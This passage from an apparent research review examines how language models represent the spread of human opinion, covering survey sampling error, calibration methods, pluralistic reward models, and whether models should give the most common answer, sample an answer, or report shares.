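The correlation measures the direction of group differences but not their size, so a model that shrank every difference to a tenth would still score 1 if its shares were known exactly. Ma and colleagues estimated the shares from sampled answers, which adds error. Each question had about 98 test respondents with eight answers each, so a group with a fifth of the respondents had around 160 answers and a standard error of up to 4 percentage points. An error that large could hide small but real differences, so the correlation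 of 0.077 for direct fitting may understate what the model had learned.

DVR had a higher correlation than the accuracy reward in all three training runs, on both seen and unseen questions, but the gain varied by topic. In one run, on unseen questions about personal health, DVR had a lower divergence than the accuracy reward (0.070 against 0.093) but also a lower correlation (0.112 against 0.138).

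A model can also get each question right for each group and still get the relationships between questions wrong, as happened when Bang and colleagues drew answers from each party's real shares. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, using World Values Survey questions and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. For each pair of questions with ordered answers, they calculated whether groups that scored higher on one also scored higher on the other. They compared the human pattern with those from two versions of the small model Phi-3, one given persona prompts and the other, OpinionGPT, fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group.

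OpinionGPT's answers to individual questions improved more than the persona-prompted model's for eight of the ten groups. But its pattern of correlations matched the human pattern less well, with a correlation of only 0.090 compared with 0.158 for the persona-prompted model. Survey noise can't explain why both scored so low, because the patterns from two random halves of the human respondents correlated at 0.999. OpinionGPT did slightly better on the size of the correlations. Each correlation in these patterns is based on only ten overlapping groups.

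### Errors in the human figures

These tests treat the survey result as the truth, but it is an estimate. With n randomly chosen respondents, the standard error of a share p is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a 30% share is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and 6.5 with 50. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* notes that the World Values Survey has more than 1,000 respondents per country, so the survey's national figures are fairly precise. Ma and colleagues accepted groups with as few as 50 responses to a question. With 50 responses, a model that reported the true 30% share would still differ from the survey's figure by more than 6.5 points about a third of the time.

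Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, prove how this noise affects squared error when a few annotators judge each item:

expected measured error = true error + average of p(1 − p)/n.

With four annotators and a 60/40 split in the population, sampling noise adds 0.06 to the expected squared error, about as much as a real error of 24 points would. This amount is the same for every model, so it doesn't change which model is expected to score best, but it can make a perfect model look poor. If s is the share of the n annotators who chose an answer, s(1 − s)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the amount added. Researchers can subtract this estimate from the squared error whenever an item has at least two annotators.

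Survey weights can change the distribution a model is tested against. Suppose graduates are 70% of a panel but 35% of the population, and 40% of graduates and 20% of everyone else say yes. The unweighted share is 34% and the weighted share is 27%, so a model that correctly reports 27% for the population looks 7 points off if the researcher omits the weights. Williams and colleagues used weights, but Ma and colleagues did not weight their targets and say their figures describe the panel, not the American public.

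Weighting reduces precision. If half of 1,000 respondents have three times the weight of the others, the sample is only as informative as 800 equally weighted people, and the standard error of a 30% share rises from 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

Each share also depends on the question's wording and answer options. If Pew had not offered "an important, but not a top priority" on education spending, the third of respondents who chose it would have had to give a different answer. Translation raises the same problem across countries, which the World Values Survey tries to limit by reusing earlier translations of repeated questions. Shares also depend on how missing answers are treated. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) kept questions with up to 20% of responses missing in a country. When 20% are missing,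 60% of those who answered is only 48% of everyone asked.

Opinions can change after a survey. If support for a policy has risen from 30% to 40% since 2018, a model that correctly reports 40% today will appear to be wrong by 10 points when compared with the 2018 survey. With 1,000 respondents, that is about seven standard errors. A fair test has to give the model the survey's date and wording, or use a new survey.

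### Correcting the stated shares

Researchers can correct systematic errors in a model's output without retraining the model. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) fit a regression that predicts the human share for an answer from the model's share, then rescale the predictions to sum to 100%.

In one of the paper's examples, the model reports a 60/20/20/0 split across four answers, while people split 25/50/10/15. The regression predicts the human share of each answer from the model's stated share. A correction based only on the stated share must give both 20% answers the same value, and the best value is 30%, the average of 50% and 10%. The corrected report is 25/30/30/15. It is calibrated, and its total variation distance from the human answers falls from 0.45 to 0.20, but it still doesn't show which of the two middle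 answers is more popular.

Tests of the calibration method covered 15 models and three surveys, using a similarity score from 0 to 100 based on Wasserstein distance. Calibration raised the score in 94.8% of settings, and the average gain across all settings was 16.3 points. For the five main models, with no demographic information in the prompt, the score rose from 64.0 to 84.6 for sampled answers and from 80.1 to 85.1 for stated shares.

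Some of this gain may have little to do with the models' predictions. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method in that comparison scored exactly 80.3 after calibration, though their scores before calibration ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. The most likely explanation is that the regression gave every answer the same share regardless of the model's output. The test set was also small, with about four of that survey's 40 questions.

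The method often worked nearly as well with five examples of human data, each giving one group's answers to one question, as with the full training set. That makes sense if the regression mostly learns to pull extreme shares towards the middle. Because the same rule applies to every group, it can make the estimates for some groups less accurate. For stated shares on a survey about science and health, the average score rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand.

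### Temperature and fine-tuning

A single temperature is an even simpler correction. Jo compared it with fine-tuning on OpinionQA, using Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model.

| Method | Mean Wasserstein distance | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.22 | None |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 | Shares for a set of training questions |
| A separate temperature for each question | 0.11 | Shares for every question, including the ones tested |
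| Fine-tuning, on test questions | 0.13 | Shares for about 1,050 training questions |

Choosing the best temperature for each question requires already knowing how the population answered it, so the result only shows how accurate the model could get by adjusting temperature alone. Fine-tuning came close to that limit on questions left out of training, probably because it can change which answers the model ranks as more likely, which adjusting temperature can't do.

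Jo also fine-tuned the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people give short answers in their own words. This task was much harder. The total variation distance on test questions fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67, and for 20% of those questions the model still produced none of the answers people gave. The model also became somewhat worse at creative tasks.

On ordered scales, raising the temperature also pulls the average answer towards the middle of the scale. For example, a temperature of 2 turns the percentages 5/85/8/1/1 into 14/57/17/6/6, which raises the mean from 2.08 to 2.34. Abels and colleagues correct this by multiplying each probability by exp(βk), where k is the answer's position on the scale, and choosing the β that restores the original mean. In this example, the result is about 20/60/14/3/3.

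The temperature for each question was chosen using people's answers to all the other questions, and the spread of the corrected answers was much closer to the human spread. The method preserves the model's mean even if that mean is wrong. To improve the mean, the full procedure also uses personas built from individual people's answers to other questions about values. It therefore needs survey data on individual respondents in each country.

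A model that needs survey data to correct it may not add anything to that data. Huang, Li and Shao point out in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* that it is hard to get results more accurate than the training set with ordinary fine-tuning. A researcher who has already put a question to 50 members of a group has an estimate with a standard error of about 6.5 points. To add anything, the corrected model must give a more accurate estimate or predict answers to questions those 50 people weren't asked.

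### Evidence from related questions

Evi-DA, a method that Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evidence-based Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models*, aims at questions nobody has asked. It works in three steps:

1. The software searches the World Values Survey for up to ten questions similar to the new one and retrieves the country's real answer shares. For each answer, it also gives a profile of the people who chose it, with eight values such as support for autonomy rated low, medium or high.
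2. The model predicts a profile of this kind for each answer to the new question.
3. The model uses the predicted profiles and the retrieved shares to state a distribution.

Reinforcement learning can then improve the second and third steps by rewarding correct profiles and a low Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real shares.

Pham and colleagues tested the method on 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and on 200 questions from 2025 about unfamiliar topics such as food and music. The newer questions reduce the chance that the results were in a model's training data. The average divergence was 0.16 on the Pew questions and 0.23 on the newer questions, where the method's divergence was up to 21% lower than that of the best competing method. On a yes/no question, 0.23 is roughly the gap between an 80/20 split and a 25/75 split, so the predictions were still poor.

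Most of Evi-DA's benefit did not depend on reinforcement learning. Evi-DA beat the earlier methods on the Pew questions even without it, and on the new topics the training made two of the smaller models worse. Pham and colleagues suggest those models were too weak at predicting the value profiles. The method needs no answers to the new question, but it needs a large survey of the same country that includes individual records.

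### Calibrating a set of reward models

The same idea can apply to the reward models that developers use in preference training. A single reward model ranks one response above another for everyone, so it represents a 60/40 split among annotators as 100/0. Halpern and colleagues train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that rank the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

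A small set of reward models can provably come close to perfect calibration, since the number needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP), so the method adds one model at a time and trains each on the errors that remain. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single reward model that always picks one response could achieve. One dataset used scores from other models instead of human annotators.

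This method can be used without knowing who the annotators are or which groups they belong to. But it requires several judgements of each pair, and many preference datasets keep only the majority's choice. The three human datasets averaged between 3.5 and 7.6 annotators per pair.

Matching how a group splits on every pair of responses still doesn't determine which response people like best. Suppose half of a group ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, and B is nobody's favourite. If the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits 50/50, but half the group likes B best and nobody likes A best. To tell these groups apart, developers would have to ask annotators to rank all three responses or name their favourite.

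## Which answer people should be given: arguments and user studies

Even a perfectly accurate distribution is not always the right answer to give. A voter who wants to know how much support a ballot measure has needs the percentages for and against, but a program that must vote yes or no needs a single answer. The choice between the three answers therefore depends on what information the model has, what people will do with the answer, and what is fair.

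### The case for the most common answer

If a model always gives the group's most common answer, a developer can check that answer once and know what every user will see. It also matches the view of a randomly chosen member of the group more often than any other answer would.

A model that gives only the most common answer can present a view held by 51% of a group as "what the group thinks". How unfair this is depends on whether the same people are in the minority every time. Suppose a country splits 60/40 on many unrelated questions, and everyone is equally likely to be in the majority on each. The most common answer then matches each person's view about 60% of the time. But if 90% of people agree on every question and the same 10%, perhaps a religious minority, always disagree, the most common answer never matches the minority's view.

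In the second country, sampled answers would match members of the majority 90% of the time, but would still match members of the minority only 10% of the time. The average over the whole country would fall from 90% with the mode to 82%. Sampling gives everyone equal influence on the answers, so someone who thinks that is what fairness means will prefer it to the mode, while someone who wants to match as many people as possible will not.

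### Drawing a view by lot

A sampled answer works like random dictatorship, a voting rule that Gibbard (1977) describes in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. One ballot is drawn at random, and the option ranked first on it wins. An option that 30% of voters rank first therefore wins 30% of the time.

The lottery gives nobody a reason to lie. Suppose 40% of a group like A best, 35% like B best, and 25% like C best but prefer B to A. If the most common answer is chosen, A wins. C's supporters can get a result they prefer by claiming to like B best, because B then wins with 60%. Under the lottery, the same lie would only move 25 percentage points of probability from C to B, which they like less than C.

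Gibbard proved that hardly any other rules have this property. If voters rank the options without ties and nobody can ever gain by lying, the rule must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter or can only choose between two fixed options. If there are at least three options and the rule must also never choose an option that everyone ranks below some other option, it must pick one voter by lottery and choose that voter's favorite option. Treating all voters alike then means giving each an equal chance of being picked.

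Gibbard called such rules "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions. One problem is that they miss compromises. Suppose half of a group ranks the options A, C, B and the other half ranks them B, C, A. If everyone values their favourite at 1, C at 0.9 and their least favourite at 0, the lottery gives each person 0.5 on average. Choosing C would give everyone 0.9, but the lottery never chooses C because nobody ranks it first.

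The guarantee also does not hold when people are indifferent between options. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of the rule to ballots with ties is both efficient and resistant to strategic lying, even under a much weaker standard of resistance.

For most language models, sampling's protection against lying is a minor benefit, because people who answered a Pew survey in 2018, for example, did not know that a model would later be used to represent their views. This protection matters more on platforms where people instruct an agent and know how it will use their views. Equal influence is the more relevant argument for sampling, but it requires random draws, and GPT-4o's draws were not random.

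### One voice at full confidence

Over many uses, sampling presents every view in proportion, but each user usually sees only one sampled answer. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) use a 2022 survey of American adults to imagine a model that, when asked about the shape of the Earth, answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%. The model would confidently tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat.

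Wagner and Abend would rather the model reply that most people believe the Earth is round and that some believe it is flat despite the scientific evidence. They point out that their objection to giving one sampled answer holds even if every opinion is legitimate, because that answer hides the disagreement that sampling is supposed to represent. Labelling the answer as one randomly chosen person's view would remove the false confidence, but the user still wouldn't learn what anyone else thinks.

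Wagner and Abend's second point is that the share of people who believe something is not the probability that it is true. A model that has read the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a 10% chance just because 10% of people believe in it. They criticise research that treats the two as the same, including Meister and colleagues' benchmark.

That criticism seems too broad. "Is the Earth flat?" and "What do Americans believe about the shape of the Earth?" are different questions, and 10% is part of the right answer to the second. Meister and colleagues asked models to predict the answers of named groups, so the human distribution was the correct target. The danger is in using a model trained for that task to answer ordinary factual questions.

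Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting a sampling model to a window of reasonable answers to keep it from producing harmful views. The developer then decides whose views to leave out, and the model no longer represents the whole group. For example, if the developer removes the 10% view from a 60/30/10 split, the remaining shares become 67/33.

Sorensen and colleagues also ask which population a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should represent, such as its users, the citizens of the user's country or everyone in the world. A view that 10% of Americans hold could be the majority view elsewhere. Giving the most common view, sampling a view and reporting the full distribution all require choosing a population, but a model that reports the distribution can name the population in its reply. For many open-ended questions, no data exist on how often people in any population give each answer.

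### The case for stating the shares

A model that reports a distribution can mention a harmful or false view without voicing it. For example, "About 10% of American adults say the Earth is flat" is a true statement about Americans, and readers can check it against a survey. A single sampled answer is almost impossible to prove wrong, because the model could have drawn any view that somebody holds.

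But the percentage of people who hold each view doesn't show why they hold it. If 8% of Americans call education spending "a lower priority", some may think schools waste money and others may care more about health care. A reader who wants to understand the disagreement or find a compromise needs to know those reasons. Wagner and Abend also note that listing options with their probabilities quickly becomes impractical when the answers are long, as with stories.

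Exact figures can suggest more knowledge than the model has. A reply of "54%" looks like a poll result, but in Meister and colleagues' tests, even the most accurate model put more than a fifth of people on the wrong answer. "Roughly half" would be more honest unless the model is quoting a survey, which it should then name and date. Wagner and Abend accept that models often state probabilities badly, but argue that better training can fix this because accurate statements are at least the right goal.

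### Whether people feel represented

The studies of accuracy don't show how people react when a model describes their views. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,208 Americans, recruited to match the country by age, gender, ethnicity and party. The 60 questions covered political disputes, such as gun control, and broader matters, such as religion and family.

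Each participant did three things for each of three questions:

1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers from eight language models and rated how far each represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people.

An algorithm then grouped people who had voted similarly, and the researchers treated each group as one viewpoint. People approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups reflected real differences but overlapped.

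A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4. The model's score is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of the six viewpoints, held by about 61% and 5% of participants, so it scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. The other seven models covered none.

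The table shows scores over all 60 questions, adjusted for differences between questions in the case of individual models and their average.

| Answer | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (lowest) | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Average of eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 (highest) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| All eight models' answers combined | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Hypothetical answer covering only the largest viewpoint | 0.17 | 0.52 |

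The models' rankings depended heavily on the topic. On the 15 political questions, o4-mini had the highest unweighted score and DeepSeek V3 the lowest. On the other 45 questions, DeepSeek V3 had the highest and o4-mini the second lowest.

The weighted score is probably more informative, because the unweighted score counts a viewpoint held by one person as much as one held by dozens. Only about 60 people answered each question, and the published scores for the question on gay conversion therapy imply that 11 of its 13 viewpoints were held by one person each.

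The last row of the table is the closest the study comes to a modal answer. Its weighted score beats seven of the eight models, but this may overstate the case for the mode, because the researchers calculated the score by assuming that everyone with the most popular view would feel represented. The models' actual answers often failed to satisfy that group, and a bare "yes" might too, because people who agree on a policy can have different reasons.

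On the same assumption, a sampled answer would do no better than the most common answer. It would also cover only one viewpoint, and its expected weighted score could be no higher, just as under right-or-wrong scoring.

Nobody in the study rated a reported distribution. Such an answer would score 1 if people felt represented by seeing their view listed with its share, and close to 0 if they wanted the answer to give their reasons. Researchers could settle this by showing participants the shares alone, the reasons alone, and both together. They should also test what people learn about public opinion, since someone can feel well represented by an answer that greatly exaggerates how many people agree with them.

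A broader answer may also look less neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study of perceived political slant. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. This is weak evidence because the comparison included only seven models.

### One person asking what a group thinks

For this use, the reported distribution is the best starting point. The person has asked about the group, will probably ask only once, and can't infer the split from just the most common answer or one sampled answer. A good reply would give rounded shares, name the population and the source, and add the main reasons behind each view. For the question on long-term care, it could say that in a 2018 Pew survey about as many Americans expected older people to pay for their own care as expected their families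 to pay, and somewhat fewer expected the government to pay.

The model also has to recognise whether a person is asking about a subject or about people's opinions of it. Someone who asks what parents believe about vaccines should get a breakdown of opinion. Giving a breakdown to someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism would make a settled question look open.

### A simulated survey

The stated shares are the best basis here too. If the researcher needs individual respondents, an outside program can draw them from those shares. Giving only the most common answer is unsuitable because it removes the variation that surveys measure.

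Testing a questionnaire before its launch is a partial exception, because reaching rare answers matters more than getting their shares right. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) describes using simulated respondents to find combinations of answers that lead to a missing page or an endless loop. If a faulty page appears only after two unrelated answers, each given by 10% of people, modal respondents would never reach it, and it would take about 300 sampled respondents to have a 95% chance of reaching it. If each question has three options and a program picks among them at random with equal probability, 26 respondents are enough for the same chance.

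Rothschild and colleagues, writing as a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), rate simulated responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. They think the risk is lowest when simulated responses are used to test questionnaires, higher when they fill gaps in human data, and highest when they replace human respondents. They warn that simulated answers can hide real variation and seem more representative than they are. They also suspect that models are least accurate for the groups that are most expensive to survey, where using models would save researchers the most money.

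AAPOR's members then amended their *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June. The amended code defines research participants as human beings and excludes AI-generated responses. Under the code, researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey". If they include such data in a study of public opinion, they must identify it, describe how they generated it, give the number of human responses and report how they validated the AI's output.

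AAPOR tells researchers to claim only the precision that their methods justify. Its code doesn't favor either sampled answers or reported distributions, but this rule is relevant to the choice. If a model estimates a share at 60% and the true share is 45%, drawing a million answers from the model would not reduce that error. Yet a file of 1,000 simulated respondents looks like 1,000 interviews, so people may apply the usual margin of error to it. A reported distribution makes it easier to see that the whole result is one model's estimate.

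Some organisations have gone further and do not use simulated opinion data. Pew's Courtney Kennedy said in May 2026 that Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains why the poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne leaves such data out.

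### Labels for training data

The right label depends on why annotators disagree. If a question has a correct answer and annotators make independent mistakes, the majority label is best. Five annotators who are each right 80% of the time have a correct majority 94% of the time, while a label drawn from one of them is right 80% of the time. Wagner and Abend use a case like this to show that the share of annotators who choose an answer can understate the probability that it is correct. The argument fails if the annotators share a misconception, because they will then tend to make the same mistake.

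If annotators disagree because they hold different values, the share who chose each label is worth keeping. Suppose 30% of annotators judge a post unsafe. The majority label is "safe", and a model trained only on majority labels can't later apply a rule such as "hide anything that at least 20% of people consider unsafe". A developer who has the shares can choose or change that threshold after the annotators have finished.

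Some training software accepts only one label per example. In that case, using a randomly chosen annotator's label preserves the split among annotators on average over many examples, which using the majority label does not. When the software accepts the share of annotators who chose each label, Suh and colleagues' results suggest that using those shares is better.

A dataset often contains both kinds of disagreement. Storing every annotator's label lets developers decide later which items have a right answer.

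### A delegate with one vote

A delegate that represents one person should normally give that person's most likely answer. Its estimate of the probabilities still helps it decide whether to ask the person first. It can vote if it is 95% sure, but if it is only 52% sure, it should ask when there is time.

Representing a group is harder. Suppose ten delegates each represent a district that supports a proposal by 60% to 40%. If they all vote for their district's majority view, the result is 10 to 0, which has the right winner but hides the opposition. If each delegate instead votes at random with 60/40 odds, the average result is 6 to 4, but there is a 17% chance that the less popular side wins and a 20% chance of a tie. With 100 delegates, the less popular side's chance of winning falls to about 2%.

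Modal votes can also produce the wrong result. If two of three equally sized districts support a proposal by 51% to 49% and the third opposes it unanimously, modal delegates pass it by 2 to 1, although only 34% of people support it. If the rules let delegates split their votes, each can divide its vote in the same proportions as its district, and the proposal loses by 1.98 to 1.02. Splitting votes solves the problem without randomness, provided that the shares are accurate.

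When a single delegate makes the whole decision, the case for a lottery depends on how often the decision recurs and how much harm a bad outcome would do. An assistant that orders a weekly office lunch could reasonably draw lots, so that the 10% who want Thai food get it about five times a year. It should not draw lots on whether to delete the office's shared files, because a 10% chance of an irreversible act that 90% oppose is too high. Sorensen and colleagues likewise say that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.
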